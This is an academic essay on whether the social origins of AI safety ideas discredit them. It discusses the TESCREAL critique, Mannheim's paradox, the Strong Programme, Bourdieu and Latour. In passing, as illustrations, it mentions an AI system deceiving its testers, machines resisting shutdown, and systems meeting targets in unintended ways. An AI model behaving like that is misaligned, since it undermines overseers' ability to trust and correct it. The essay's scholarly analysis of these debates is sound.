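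The result about statistics is a *reductio ad absurdum* of the rule. Because the rule has an absurd consequence, it is false, and ancestry alone discredits neither AI safety nor AI ethics. Someone could instead keep the rule and conclude that AI ethicists, who use eugenicists' methods, are as discredited as everyone else. This response, called levelling, would leave AI safety discredited too.

A writer's choice of example usually shows whether they are offering a reductio or levelling. A reductio needs an example that both sides want to keep, and regression is ideal because Gebru and Yudkowsky can both rely on it. A writer who is levelling picks something they would be happy to see discredited, such as the critics' own funding or motives. That can be satisfying, but it relies on the rule that the reductio was supposed to refute.

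Adelstein starts with a clear reductio and ends by calling people who use the TESCREAL label "fundamentally unserious people guided by ideology". Earlier in the same essay, Adelstein attributes Torres's views to a bias towards the status quo and a wish not to contradict "social justice platitudes", but gives no evidence about Torres to support either explanation. Adelstein also groups the critics with people who smear moderate Muslims by pointing to terrorists, because Adelstein thinks both make the same mistake in reasoning. This comparison is fairer, but only to the extent that they do make the same mistake.

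Brennan similarly finishes by tracing Torres's critique to "a complete rejection of technological progress". Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and Brennan argues well against that proposal by pointing out that for most of history only half of all children lived to fifteen, while 96% do now. However, a person who is wrong about economic growth may still be right about longtermism. Hughes and Sennesh call the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory and say that this style of analysis is always misleading, which invites readers to dismiss the thesis because of its association with other conspiracy theories. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, goes furthest. It offers a rival genealogy that traces the critics' own ideas to twentieth-century theology. Even if that history is accurate, it doesn't change the rule about pedigrees.

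### Influence that continues

Gebru and Torres can accept everything said here about statistics, because they also hold that the eugenicists' prejudices still influence the movement. DAIR uses the words "as a result" to present this influence as a consequence of the movement's ancestry. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, likewise says that the TESCREAL bundle "relies on" the first eugenicists' conceptions of IQ and intelligence.

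This reply avoids the reductio, since nobody thinks that a bias auditor who calculates a correlation has absorbed Pearson's opinion of Jewish immigrants. But the same fact undermines the inference in "as a result". If people can now use Pearson's methods to expose racial discrimination without adopting his attitudes, eugenic roots don't guarantee eugenic attitudes a century later. The critics have to show the influence independently, and the history can only help to explain its origin.

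Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist, tried to show such an influence in Pearson's own work. Pearson devised a second kind of correlation for data in two categories, which treats the categories as two parts of a hidden, continuous scale. His former assistant Udny Yule objected that this made no sense for categories like "died of smallpox" and "survived". MacKenzie argued that Pearson wanted the method because he hoped to show that ability is inherited as strongly as height, and teachers sorted children into categories of ability. MacKenzie identified one technical choice, an available alternative, and a reason why a eugenicist would prefer Pearson's method, so his argument gives no reason to doubt the rest of statistics.

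A comparable case against AI safety would have to name an assumption, show that people in the field still hold it, and show that their estimates of the risk depend on it. The most promising candidate is again the belief that intelligence is a single quantity. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind talk of AGI, makes much of this case. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use factor analysis to summarise this pattern in a single number, g. Many take g to be a general ability that causes the scores. *Unsocial Intelligence* repeats a standard objection, that factor analysis doesn't rule out other causes. For example, the scores would also rise and fall together if each test drew on many separate abilities and different tests shared some of them. Researchers who look for an equivalent of g in AI systems face the same objection.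 They can answer that g is only shorthand for the correlations, but then they can't use it to explain why a system with more of it would be more powerful.

Factor analysis is built on correlations, so the theory of g and the bias audit both go back to Galton. The theory of g makes a doubtful inference from the correlations, which the audit need not do, and we can see this difference only by examining their reasoning. The objection to g also doesn't depend on the theory's connection to Galton.

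Even if the objection to g succeeds, it would still be unclear how much of the case for AI risk depends on g. Researchers could test this by giving people two versions of the case, one that describes a superintelligence far above us on a single scale and one that lists particular abilities, such as writing software, persuading people and planning ahead. If people who believe in a single scale found the first version alarming and the second unconvincing, that would be good evidence that their worry depends on that assumption. If both versions worried them equally, critics would need to look for a different assumption behind the worry.

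*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) distinguishes a concept, such as justice, from the conceptions of it that different groups hold, and treats the ideas criticised under the TESCREAL label as one conception of AI safety. On this view, a successful genealogical critique would discredit that conception. People who reject it could still work to prevent catastrophes, without assuming a single scale of intelligence or hoping for a posthuman future.

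## Mannheim's paradox: whether a social theory of ideas undermines itself

The worry that a critique of the origins of other people's beliefs will also apply to the critic's own is much older than the argument over AI. In a 1919 lecture, the sociologist Max Weber warned Germany's revolutionaries that the Marxist theory of history was not a cab they could leave whenever they liked. If class explained factory owners' beliefs, it explained those of Marxists too. Karl Mannheim, a Hungarian sociologist who taught at Heidelberg, made this problem central to *Ideology and Utopia*, published in German in 1929 and in an expanded English version in 1936.

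In 1920s Germany, Communists, Social Democrats, Catholics, liberals, conservatives and Nazis competed for power under the Weimar Republic. According to Social Theory Applied's *Knowledge and the question of objectivity* (2019), politicians tended to cast their opponents as ideologues while excusing themselves. Marxists had developed this technique by explaining liberal economics as the outlook of the business class. Mannheim noticed that the other parties had adopted it in response, and that by 1929 all sides were using it against one another. His book drew more than thirty major papers in reply, including ones by Hannah Arendt and Herbert Marcuse.

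### Whose ideas count as ideology

In the chapter that Eagleton (1994) reprints in *Ideology*, Mannheim distinguishes a particular conception of ideology from a total one. People use the particular conception when they distrust some of an opponent's statements because the opponent has an interest in making them. Suppose a mill owner says that a shorter working day would ruin the industry. A trade unionist who suspects the owner of protecting profits, whether by lying or by wishful thinking, is using the particular conception. The two still agree about what would settle the matter, and they could check the mill's accounts.

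The total conception applies to the opponent's whole way of thinking, including its concepts. A Marxist might say that the mill owner sees work as a commodity which free individuals buy and sell, and that people think this way because they live in a capitalist society. Checking the accounts no longer helps, because they list wages as a cost alongside coal and so already treat work as a commodity. The owner may be sincere, and the total conception doesn't have to involve a hidden motive. E-International Relations' *Karl Mannheim's Sociology of Political Knowledge* gives the example of taste, since a group's political ideas may serve its interests but its fashions are much harder to explain that way.

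Both conceptions appear in the dispute over AI. When David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a billion dollars from effective altruists, he used the particular conception, and people could test his claim by finding out what the money paid for. The claim that AI safety took its idea of intelligence from eugenics uses the total conception, and it could be true even of a researcher with no rich donors and nothing to gain.

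Mannheim's other distinction concerns how widely an analyst applies the total conception. In the special formulation, the analyst explains only the opponent's outlook by its social position and assumes that the analyst's own is correct. In the general formulation, the analyst explains "all points of view, including his own" in this way. Mannheim thought that Marxists had stopped at the special formulation. So has anyone who traces AI safety to transhumanism and Silicon Valley money but regards AI ethics as what people naturally believe once they look at the facts. To reach the general formulation, this critic would have to apply the same method to AI ethics, asking which university departments, professions and political movements it came from, and why people in the field notice some harms sooner than others.

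### From unmasking to paradox

Mannheim thought the general formulation hardly avoidable, but it creates a problem. In *Ideology as a Cultural System*, an essay of 1964, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz described sociologists' attempts to escape from "what may be called" Mannheim's Paradox. The phrasing suggests that Geertz was coining the name, and he usually gets the credit for it. He compared it to Zeno's puzzle about Achilles and the tortoise. Zeno had raised doubts about mathematical reasoning, and Mannheim raised them about the objectivity of sociology. Written out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

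1. Social position determines what people believe about history, politics and society.
2. If social position determines a belief, the belief is unjustified.
3. So nobody's beliefs about history, politics and society are justified.
4. Line 1 is a belief about society.
5. So nobody is justified in believing line 1.

Line 1 states the general formulation. Unmasking depends on line 2, because without it an account of where the mill owner's ideas came from would only be biography and give no reason to doubt them. The Weimar parties applied line 2 to each other but not to themselves, which the general formulation doesn't allow. Anyone who follows the argument to line 5 no longer has a reason to accept line 1, and therefore has none to accept line 3. Line 2 is open to the same objection, because Mannheim held that theories of knowledge are as much a product of society as the rest of our thinking.

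Mannheim's paradox isn't a logical contradiction, although people often call it one. Suppose an office worker says, "Everything anyone here says about pay is false." That can't be true, because if it were, it would be false along with everything else said there about pay. But suppose the worker says instead that nobody in the office has good grounds for anything they say about pay. That could well be true, though you couldn't learn it by taking the worker's word for it.

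Mannheim's paradox resembles the worker's second remark. Social position could determine what everyone thinks about society, even if nobody could justify believing that it does. So if a defender of AI safety shows that a critic's argument runs into the paradox, both may still be biased, but the critic can no longer use a general theory about society as a reason to dismiss other people's views.

One way out is to explain ideas without judging them. Max Scheler, the philosopher who coined the term "sociology of knowledge", more or less did this. According to *Karl Mannheim and the Sociology of Knowledge*, he wanted the discipline to explain only when and in what circumstances ideas emerge, win acceptance or disappear. Mannheim allowed this as one approach, provided the researcher stopped trying to unmask anybody. A historian of the AI debate could work this way. But Mannheim also wanted sociology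 to help people decide what to believe, so he needed something to replace line 2.

### How much the theory covers

Mannheim applied line 1 to history, politics, the social sciences and everyday thinking, but not to mathematics or the exact natural sciences. A reader can often tell from a page of history whether its writer was a Marxist, but can't tell from "2 × 2 = 4" who thought it or where. Later sociologists of science, in what they called the Strong Programme, accused him of losing his nerve by exempting these fields. His own theory is about society, so the exemption doesn't cover it.

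If Mannheim is right, the social background of people who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe should raise more doubt about their claims about society than about their technical claims. People of any background can test whether a given program keeps running after an instruction to stop. The claim that companies will race each other past the point of safety is a judgement about society, and so is the opposite claim, that they will behave responsibly.

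Line 1 can also be read in a stronger or weaker sense. Mannheim used two German words for the tie between thought and social position, one meaning "bound" and the other only "connected", as Mendel explains in *Mannheim's Free-Floating Intelligentsia*. If thought is only connected to position, evidence can influence it too. Line 2 is then much weaker, because social position no longer excludes causes that track the truth.

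### Relationism

Mannheim's main answer to the paradox was to deny line 2. He didn't think an idea's social roots necessarily lead to error. People who live closely with others understand them better than a stranger does, and he thought that a position in society could likewise let people see things that are hard to see from elsewhere.

A story from Machiavelli shows how people's position can change their opinions by giving them better evidence. After the Florentines drove out the Medici in 1494, some of the government's critics took office and changed their minds. The public blamed corruption, and a saying went round that these men had one mind in the piazza and another in the palace. Mannheim mentions the saying as an early sign of suspicion about ideology. But the *Précis of Mannheim's Ideology and Utopia* also quotes Machiavelli's own explanation, which was that the new officials had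 learned the particulars. Similarly, an engineer who joins an AI company and starts to worry less about AI may have sold out or may have learned how the systems work, and the change of job alone doesn't show which.

Mannheim's view, which he called relationism, is that people can state certain truths about history and society only from a particular standpoint, but that these truths are not arbitrary. His example is a peasant's son who moves to the city and starts to recognise his relatives' opinions as rustic. Instead of arguing about each opinion separately, he connects them all with village life. For Mannheim, this raises the suspicion that the opinions are only part of the truth, though it doesn't refute them, because the villagers may have mistaken facts about village life for facts about people in general.

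Mannheim took relativism to imply that everybody is right and nobody is. He thought people reached that conclusion by holding historical knowledge to the standard of "2 × 2 = 4" and finding that it fell short. He argued that this standard belonged to one period in the history of philosophy, and that not even a god could state a historical truth in that form, because historians have to use concepts that arose in history.

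Many readers have suspected that relationism is relativism under another name. *Relativism in the Sociology of Knowledge* (Faragó, 2002) notes that some critics deny any real difference between the two. Georg Lukács, a Marxist philosopher and former friend of Mannheim's from Budapest, joked that the difference was like that between a yellow devil and a green one.

To someone in the square, the church is to the left of the town hall, and to someone on the hill behind, it is to the right. Both are correct, but neither would be correct whatever they said. Once they say where they are standing, they can agree, because "seen from the square, the church is on the left" is true for everyone. If relationism is like this, it differs from relativism, but it relies on truths that hold from every standpoint, which Mannheim said students of history should give up hoping for. If even statements that specify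 the standpoint are true for some groups and false for others, relationism is a kind of relativism.

His remark about historical concepts doesn't avoid this problem. Nobody could have said that Germany had hyperinflation in 1923 without living in a society that used money and had an idea of inflation. But anyone who learns the concept can check that prices were doubling every few days by that autumn, and the answer doesn't depend on their class. Society greatly influences which statements people can make, but it doesn't follow that it decides which of them are true.

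Lukács instead avoided the paradox by defending the special formulation. He argued that workers' position in a capitalist economy enables them to understand it as a whole, so Marxism is not just another ideology. He thought that treating it as one left no way to tell true consciousness from false. His solution has the same circularity as feminist standpoint theory, which partly descends from it.

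### Insight and error

Alexander von Schelting, an expert on Max Weber's methods, objected in 1934 that the origin of an idea has no bearing on whether it is true. Mannheim had already partly agreed, telling a congress of sociologists in Zurich in 1928 that nobody could draw direct conclusions about an idea's truth from a social account of how it arose. Suspecting that a view is partial is also much milder than calling it false. Schelting's better point was that Mannheim presented his own findings about classes and their ideas as true in the ordinary sense. If Mannheim asks everyone else to name their standpoint, he ought to name his own, and it is unclear what remains of his findings for a reader who doesn't share it.

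The philosopher Max Horkheimer, who soon became the leading figure of the Frankfurt School, made a more damaging criticism in *A New Concept of Ideology?* (1930). "Why is the insight not just as situationally determined as the error?" he asked. If true and false beliefs both have social roots, we can't use the presence of those roots to tell which beliefs are true. This agrees with Mannheim's rejection of line 2, but Mannheim resisted Horkheimer's next conclusion, that if all thought is ideological, calling an idea ideology is no longer an accusation. Marx had used the word to accuse, for example to charge that an idea helped to make an unjust society look natural.

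If the general theory discredits the beliefs it explains, it also discredits itself, and if it doesn't, it survives but nobody can use it against an opponent. Horkheimer's colleague Theodor Adorno later complained that the sociology of knowledge "calls everything into question and criticizes nothing" (quoted in Reynolds (2021), *The Sociologist of Knowledge in the Positivism Dispute*).

A critic of AI safety who accepts the general formulation is in the same position. Under relationism, the critic can also use a belief's origins to work out where the belief is likely to be incomplete.

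### Combining the perspectives

If each standpoint reveals part of the truth, someone might be able to combine the parts. Mannheim attempted this with the politics of his own time. He thought that bureaucrats turn every political problem into one of administration and overlook the interests behind the laws they apply. Traditional conservatives understand customs that nobody planned. Liberals trust in rational discussion and underestimate the role of emotion. Socialists are good at finding class interests behind other people's ideals. Fascists had seen that a determined group can seize power in a crisis, but they did not understand the longer history that produces such crises.

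A synthesis can include what fascists know about how coups succeed without giving any weight to what they want. As Mendel points out, Mannheim meant a selection and not the average of everybody's demands. In Mannheim's method, people who share an outlook can settle their disagreements by their common standards, but people with different outlooks must first work out how to translate each other's claims. They can then tell which disagreements come from the difference in outlook and which come from somebody's mistake.

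Mannheim needed a standard for choosing among perspectives. He favoured whichever took in the most and dealt best with the evidence, and he also judged ideas by whether they still fitted their time. One of his examples is a landowner who still thinks of his labourers as a patriarch would, although his estate has become a capitalist business. Horkheimer found this second test circular. To call the landowner out of date, Mannheim has to assume that the estate really is capitalist, and that assumption is part of a theory of society. If he says the theory is simply correct, he has exempted it from the general formulation. If he says it suits the age, he is relying on a theory of the age to decide which theories suit it.

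Horkheimer is right that Mannheim needs an account of society that he can't treat as just another perspective. But in practice there are fairly ordinary ways to show that the landowner is mistaken, such as finding out whether the estate hires labourers by the season and turns them out when the price of grain falls. A conservative and a socialist could agree on the answer because their outlooks overlap more than the total conception suggests. This is some reason to think that Mannheim exaggerated how differently people in different social positions see the world.

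The political theorist Peter Breiner thinks the famous paradox is only a step towards a more persistent one, which is close to Horkheimer's problem. Anyone who tests ideologies against political reality needs a picture of that reality, and the competing ideologies have already influenced the picture. On Breiner's reading, Mannheim responds by using the insights of conservatism, liberalism and socialism to expose one another's blind spots. The resulting synthesis is temporary, and people will have to redo it as politics changes. This defence gives up any claim to a final view of society, which is probably wise, but people still need some shared evidence, like the estate's hiring records, to tell an insight from a blind spot.

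Markus Seidel, a philosopher of science, gives Mannheim a more limited defence. He argues that the Polish physician Ludwik Fleck, whose work on styles of thought in science many philosophers admire, answered the charge of relativism in almost the same terms as Mannheim. If so, it is inconsistent to praise Fleck's answer and reject Mannheim's. Seidel says he would probably side with the answer's opponents himself. He also asks how anyone could translate between two outlooks if their concepts are as different as Mannheim and Fleck sometimes suggest.

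### The people in between

Mannheim thought that intellectuals were best placed to carry out the synthesis because they come from many classes and their education exposes them to arguments from every side. He borrowed a phrase from Alfred Weber and called them the *freischwebende Intelligenz*, or free-floating intelligentsia, which the English edition translated as "socially unattached". Despite the name, he described them as only relatively classless. In a later essay that Mendel quotes, he placed them "between, but not above, the classes" and accepted that individual intellectuals often take a side.

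Mannheim's Italian contemporary Antonio Gramsci rejected even this. He thought that established intellectuals who consider themselves independent usually serve the ruling class, and that their sense of independence is itself ideology. Each rising class also produces its own intellectuals, who speak from within it.

Karl Popper mocked the idea in chapter 23 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), remarking that people who explain others' opinions by their social position invite the same treatment with an "irresistible hospitality". If the theory is correct, each group will believe that it alone is free from bias, so we should expect intellectuals to produce a theory in which intellectuals see furthest. This objection works well against the special status of the intelligentsia because it uses only Mannheim's own theory. But it doesn't show that intellectuals are no better than others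 at seeing several sides of a question. That could be tested, for example by asking people from different occupations to write a case for a view they disagree with and having its supporters mark the results.

Popper also thought that Mannheim was looking for objectivity in the wrong place. He imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories on his island and writing papers that agreed with modern science. Crusoe's results might all be correct, but only he could check them. For Popper, scientific objectivity comes from many people criticising each other's work in public, so it doesn't matter much if each of them is prejudiced. This answers line 2 better than the free-floating intelligentsia does. A belief that began in a narrow social setting can become well justified if people from other settings have tried hard to refute it and failed. Mannheim came close to saying this when he wrote that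 clashing with opposite points of view tends to correct a narrow one.

Popper returned to the subject in 1961 with a story that Reynolds retells. An anthropologist sat through a discussion among scholars from several fields at a conference, then announced that he had ignored what people were saying and studied their talk as behaviour. Popper thought the sociology of knowledge was partly to blame for this attitude. It makes the anthropologist impossible to answer, because he would treat any answer as more behaviour. Someone who responds to every warning about AI by asking who paid for it has much the same attitude.

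It is less clear that Mannheim did. Reynolds observes that Mannheim's critics blamed him for opposite things, since Popper saw him as an enemy of the open society and Adorno as a defender of the existing order. Reynolds thinks both overlooked Mannheim's interest in how people learn to be critical, which for intellectuals has to include criticizing their own position. This is a fair description of what Mannheim wanted, and it makes him more attractive than Popper's anthropologist. But it doesn't answer Popper's worry that the people who feel surest of having overcome their prejudices are often the most prejudiced. Self-examination needs outside checks, and Mannheim says much less about them than Popper does.

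### What each side of the AI debate can see

A relationist would ask what each camp's position helps it notice and what that position tends to hide. Suppose a government wants an AI system to decide applications for disability benefits. Someone from AI ethics will probably ask which applicants the system wrongly refuses and whether they can appeal. An industry optimist may point to the months people now wait for a decision. Someone from AI safety may ask whether the system could learn to meet its targets in ways nobody intended, and whether staff could still notice and correct it. All three concerns are worth considering, and a minister who dismissed one camp because of where its ideas came from would overlook its concern.

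Each camp's habits can also lead it to overlook things. People who spend their days with victims of existing software may judge future systems by the failures of present ones. A researcher who thinks mainly about human survival can easily treat a few thousand wrongful refusals as minor. The optimist sees the benefits of speed every day at work and seldom meets the people harmed by the mistakes. These are guesses about how such positions affect people's attention, and some members of each camp won't fit them, but they are useful for deciding what to check.

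Mannheim's advice about translation also applies here. AI ethicists who dismiss superintelligence as hype may mean that current products are less clever than companies claim, while AI safety researchers who warn about it may be talking about systems that don't exist yet. Both could be right. Once they have cleared up such misunderstandings, they may still disagree about whether people could keep control of a far more capable machine.

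A synthesis can't include both answers to that question, and giving each side some credit won't make either answer more accurate. The two camps would have to agree on evidence that could change their minds, such as how reliably people can correct AI systems as the systems become more capable, and let both camps check the results.

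## The view that everyone should be explained socially, critics included

Max Horkheimer asked Mannheim why insights should have fewer social causes than errors. In the 1970s a group at the University of Edinburgh answered that they don't, and made it a rule of research to look for the social causes of both. Someone who follows this rule can accept the critics' history of AI safety and a similar history of the critics themselves, because everyone's beliefs have social causes and this doesn't discredit anyone.

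The group worked in the Science Studies Unit, which the university had set up to broaden the education of science students. One of its members, David Bloor, named the approach the Strong Programme in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). As he recalled in Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), he and his colleagues had scientific backgrounds and wanted causal explanations of the kind they knew from the sciences. Timur (2022), in *Reflexivity, Relativism, and Self-Refutation*, quotes the programme's four requirements, which amount to this:

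1. Causality: sociologists look for the conditions that bring beliefs about, including causes that aren't social.
2. Impartiality: they explain true and false beliefs, and rational and irrational ones.
3. Symmetry: they use the same types of cause to explain both.
4. Reflexivity: their explanations must also apply to sociology.

Faragó finds versions of the other three principles in Mannheim, but not symmetry. Bloor directed the symmetry principle against philosophers such as Imre Lakatos, who thought that when scientists reason well, the evidence explains what they believe, so only their errors need a sociological explanation. People in the AI debate often make a similar division, explaining their own opinions by the evidence and their opponents' by money or upbringing.

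Bloor later applied symmetry to a dispute about aircraft, explaining both sides' views by their training. In the early twentieth century, British experts trained in Cambridge mathematics resisted the theory that a wing gets its lift from air circulating around it, because the theory assumed a frictionless fluid, which doesn't exist. Engineers at Göttingen in Germany, who had learned to value useful approximations, accepted the theory. Bloor's colleague Barry Barnes mentions the case in *The Problem of Relativism in the Sociology of (Scientific) Knowledge*, edited by Schantz and Seidel (2011), and says that the Germans built the better aircraft. Training led one group to the better theory and the other away from it, so showing that training caused a belief doesn't show that the belief is false.

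The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a campus group leads one student to believe that AI could wipe out humanity, and a sociology department leads another to believe that it couldn't. One of the students is right, and that student's true belief has a social cause.

Bloor also denied that causes only distort beliefs. He cited research suggesting that people learn better when somewhat anxious or hungry than when calm and fed. He held that whether a belief is true "has nothing to do with whether it has a cause", and this applies to belief in the Strong Programme as well. This is his answer to Mannheim's paradox, and it is simpler than relationism.

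Bloor told Briatte that he was asking for equal curiosity about true and false beliefs, which presupposes that some beliefs are false. Many critics had thought he was saying that all beliefs are equally valid. Bloor also called it "completely indefensible" to interpret the programme as a claim that evidence doesn't influence scientists. A symmetrical explanation of the first student's fear could therefore include both the campus group's free pizza and an experiment in which an AI system deceived its testers.

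### Siegel against Barnes

In a 1982 essay, Barnes and Bloor made the much more controversial claim that no standards or beliefs are "really rational as distinct from merely locally accepted as such". The philosopher Harvey Siegel argues in Schantz and Seidel's volume that this makes their position incoherent. Barnes and Bloor say that the balance of argument favours relativism. If they mean that it should persuade everybody, they are using a standard that isn't local. If they mean only that it favours relativism by their own local standards, they have given people with other standards no reason to agree.

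Siegel also imagines two groups of sociologists who disagree about why analytic philosophers reject relativism. One group points to the rewards at elite universities, and the other to philosophers' respect for common sense. If credibility is always local, each explanation is credible among its own supporters and nobody can say that either is better, which is awkward for a programme meant to be scientific.

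Siegel says that Barnes and Bloor rely on the fact that nobody can judge from outside every perspective. He accepts this but thinks that people can still improve the perspective they have. For example, children of three or four who can count will say that there is no number between 1 and 2. A few years later they know about 1.5 and can explain what was wrong with their earlier answer. Their new view is still a perspective, but it includes what they knew before and more.

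Barnes's chapter in the same volume defends relativism, though it doesn't answer Siegel point by point. He says that his group's relativism came from admiration for science, and that having extended scientific explanation to science itself, they welcomed its extension to their own work. His main argument is that past uses of a word never settle the next one. A row of objects, each indistinguishable in colour from its neighbour, could lead from red to yellow, so people have to decide together where "red" stops. Similarly, if "safety" covers a machine that resists being switched off, earlier uses of the word don't settle whether it also covers a chatbot that insults its users. A sociologist can ask who wanted the word to have a wider or narrower meaning.

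This is a good reason to study how people classify things, but it doesn't establish Barnes's relativism. Once people have agreed on what counts as resisting a shutdown, their agreement doesn't determine whether a given system will do it. Siegel has the stronger argument about rationality, but he doesn't object to symmetry, which he calls "perfectly compatible" with judging beliefs by standards that aren't local.

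The philosopher Robert Nola thought that reflexivity alone was enough to bring relativism back. Timur replies that reflexivity means only that something caused Bloor to believe in the Strong Programme. To get relativism from this, one has to add that whatever Bloor believes is "true for Bloor", and the four requirements don't include that. So one can accept the programme's method without its theory of truth.

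### A symmetrical study of the AI debate

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), is the closest thing to a Strong Programme study of AI safety. They studied how social, intellectual and organisational practices keep the field going by examining its career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into "one coherent 'epistemic community'", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Building the community and producing the knowledge reinforce each other, and members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations carry the ideas with them.

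They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and goes to work for a company that builds language models. Similar stories are easy to write about the other camps. A second student takes a course on algorithmic fairness, volunteers for a digital rights group, and joins an institute funded by a foundation. A third reads essays by venture capitalists, founds a start-up, and owns shares that will be worth far more if AI develops quickly. All three stories are plausible, but none is evidence of which student is right about AI.

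A symmetrical study would ask people in each camp the same questions: who first persuaded them, what they would lose by changing their minds, which objections they hear from colleagues, and whether any evidence has ever changed their views. The researchers would also need to find people who met the same influences and weren't convinced, such as students who left a campus group after a term. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the group changes people's minds or attracts people who already agree with it.

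Ahmed and colleagues reasonably chose to study one community in depth, and they say so. But their introduction isn't quite impartial in Bloor's sense. It describes AI safety as a response to "what they view as" the negative long-term consequences of AI, and AI ethics as a response to "well-documented, present-day harms". Present harms are easier to document because they have already happened, but a symmetrical study would still have to explain why some people devote their careers to these harms when most people who read the same documents do not.

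The word "coherent" may also be too strong. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts in the field, found more disagreement than outsiders might expect. The interviewer asked them to give their own views rather than defer to others, so the interviews probably brought out differences that don't show in forum discussions. Both studies could be right if people in AI safety share methods and values but reach different conclusions.

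Some researchers have studied the other camps. For "Four Years of FAccT" (2022), Benjamin Laufer and colleagues coded the papers of a leading AI ethics conference by topic, method and disciplinary root, and surveyed its community. They were studying their own field to improve it, and didn't try to explain why many of its members think extinction is a distraction. For "Owning Ethics" (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people responsible for ethics at technology companies, and argued that these people work within the industry's faith in meritocracy, technical solutions and markets. We learn something about industry from this, but less about the investors and executives who want AI to develop faster.

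Recent research still looks at one side at a time. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the tacit assumptions behind existential risk from AI and recommended paying more attention to how people use AI now. The belief that AI will stay under control has tacit assumptions too, and reviewing them in the same way would help readers compare the two.

### Bourdieu and positionality statements

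The study by Ahmed and colleagues has its own social setting, a special issue of First Monday that also included Gebru and Torres's article on TESCREAL. In their introduction to the issue, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. The Strong Programme requires researchers to ask how such a setting affects research, but it gives them little help in doing so.

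The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu tried to provide that help. Early in his career he studied unmarried peasants in Béarn, the region where he grew up, and had to work out how his own background affected what he noticed. He came to think that sociologists should study themselves with the tools they use on others, such as statistics, observation and historical research. He called this objectifying the subject of objectification. In Bourdieu's *Return to Reflexivity* (2025), the editors list three kinds of assumption that this self-study should uncover. The easiest to find come from a researcher's class, gender and path through life. Others come from the researcher's discipline and position within it. The deepest come from having the leisure to study the world without dealing with its emergencies.

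Many social scientists, and some AI ethics researchers, now include a positionality statement in their papers. In a typical one, the author might write that she is a white woman who trained in computer science and works at a British university. This covers Bourdieu's first kind of assumption and a little of the second. It leaves out which conclusions would please the author's colleagues or make a paper hard to publish, and what everyone in the field takes for granted. In *Participant Objectivation*, Bourdieu contrasted his method with the "narcissistic reflexivity" of anthropologists who, in his view, examined themselves rather than their discipline.

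Most positionality statements therefore do little more than disclose. They could do more if authors connected them to a particular decision and then checked that decision. Suppose an AI ethicist interviews safety researchers and sorts their answers into "evidence" and "ideology". The ethicist could admit to expecting ideology, ask a safety researcher to sort the same answers without seeing the first results, and report how often they disagreed. The statement would then have improved the research, but mainly by prompting the second sorting.

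Bourdieu didn't think self-examination was enough either. In *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* (1991), he describes science as a struggle for recognition in which people choose problems and methods partly to get ahead. Their work can still produce truths more or less independent of those ambitions, but only if winning requires them to use the best scientific resources available against competitors doing the same. Popper had already traced objectivity to public criticism, and Bourdieu adds that ambition can drive that criticism.

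A symmetrical study could therefore examine whom the members of each camp have to convince. An investor may need to convince only other investors. AI safety researchers, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, built an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. AI ethicists have to satisfy reviewers, who are often other AI ethicists. Rivals who share an assumption have no reason to attack it, so competition within a camp won't expose the mistakes that the whole camp makes. This is a better reason for caution than anyone's biography, and it applies to all three groups.

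### Latour's worry

Bruno Latour, another founder of science studies, came to fear that others were misusing its methods. In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004), he quotes the Republican strategist Frank Luntz, who advised politicians to keep making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue" in debates about global warming. Latour had spent years drawing attention to the uncertainty in making scientific facts. He also describes a neighbour in his village who thought him naive for believing that terrorists had attacked the United States in 2001. Like a hasty social critic, the neighbour first disbelieved what people said and then attributed events to powerful, hidden agents.

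The Luntz memo is weak evidence that climate deniers learned anything from sociologists. Tobacco companies were already spreading doubt about the dangers of smoking in the 1950s, before science studies existed. But Latour is right that the deniers' arguments resemble the sociologists', and that anyone can easily use this style of argument. AI ethicists have used it against AI safety, and David Sacks has used it against public distrust of AI. If the public learns to dismiss any warning about AI by asking who paid for it, industry optimists will gain more than AI ethicists, because the ethicists issue warnings too.

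Latour said that he wasn't renouncing his earlier work, and that he wanted critics to get closer to facts. Bloor had little sympathy for him, and told Briatte that Latour wrongly treated the Strong Programme as if it denied the material world. Symmetry offers some protection against the misuse that worried Latour, because it requires anyone who says that climate scientists warn about warming to win grants to also explain why researchers paid by oil companies don't. Even with both explanations, people still have to look at the temperature records to find out who is right.

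### What the critic gives up

When critics of AI safety accept symmetry, their explanation of the field is no longer an accusation, a consequence Horkheimer saw in Mannheim's theory. Some scientists may warn about superintelligence to feel important, as Gebru suspected, but a scientist can also feel important by telling a large audience that the danger is nonsense. Symmetry also means that Häggström's guesses about why ethicists dismiss the risk no longer count against their view.

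A critic who doesn't want the same argument to debunk their own views has to find something worse than a social cause. For example, the campus group might have hidden every good objection from its members and driven out anyone who raised one. That would be a strong reason to distrust what the members learned there. But the problem would be that the group kept objections out, which a sociology department or an AI company could also do.

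## Whether debunking arguments defeat themselves

A critic who treats some kind of origin as discrediting may have learned to do so from an origin of the same kind.

Let C be some kind of cause, such as learning a view in a close-knit group of like-minded people. The self-defeat argument is then:

1. Beliefs that come from C are unjustified.
2. The people who believe line 1 got that belief from C.
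3. So those people are not justified in believing line 1.

As with Mannheim's paradox, line 1 could still be true. To show that it is false, one has to add the premise that these people are justified in believing it, which would make their belief a counterexample. Debunkers sometimes supply this premise themselves. Suppose a critic of AI safety learned in a close-knit seminar that nobody should trust what they learn in close-knit groups. When challenged, the critic replies that the seminar presented excellent arguments for the principle. If it did, close-knit groups can pass on justified beliefs, and the principle is false.

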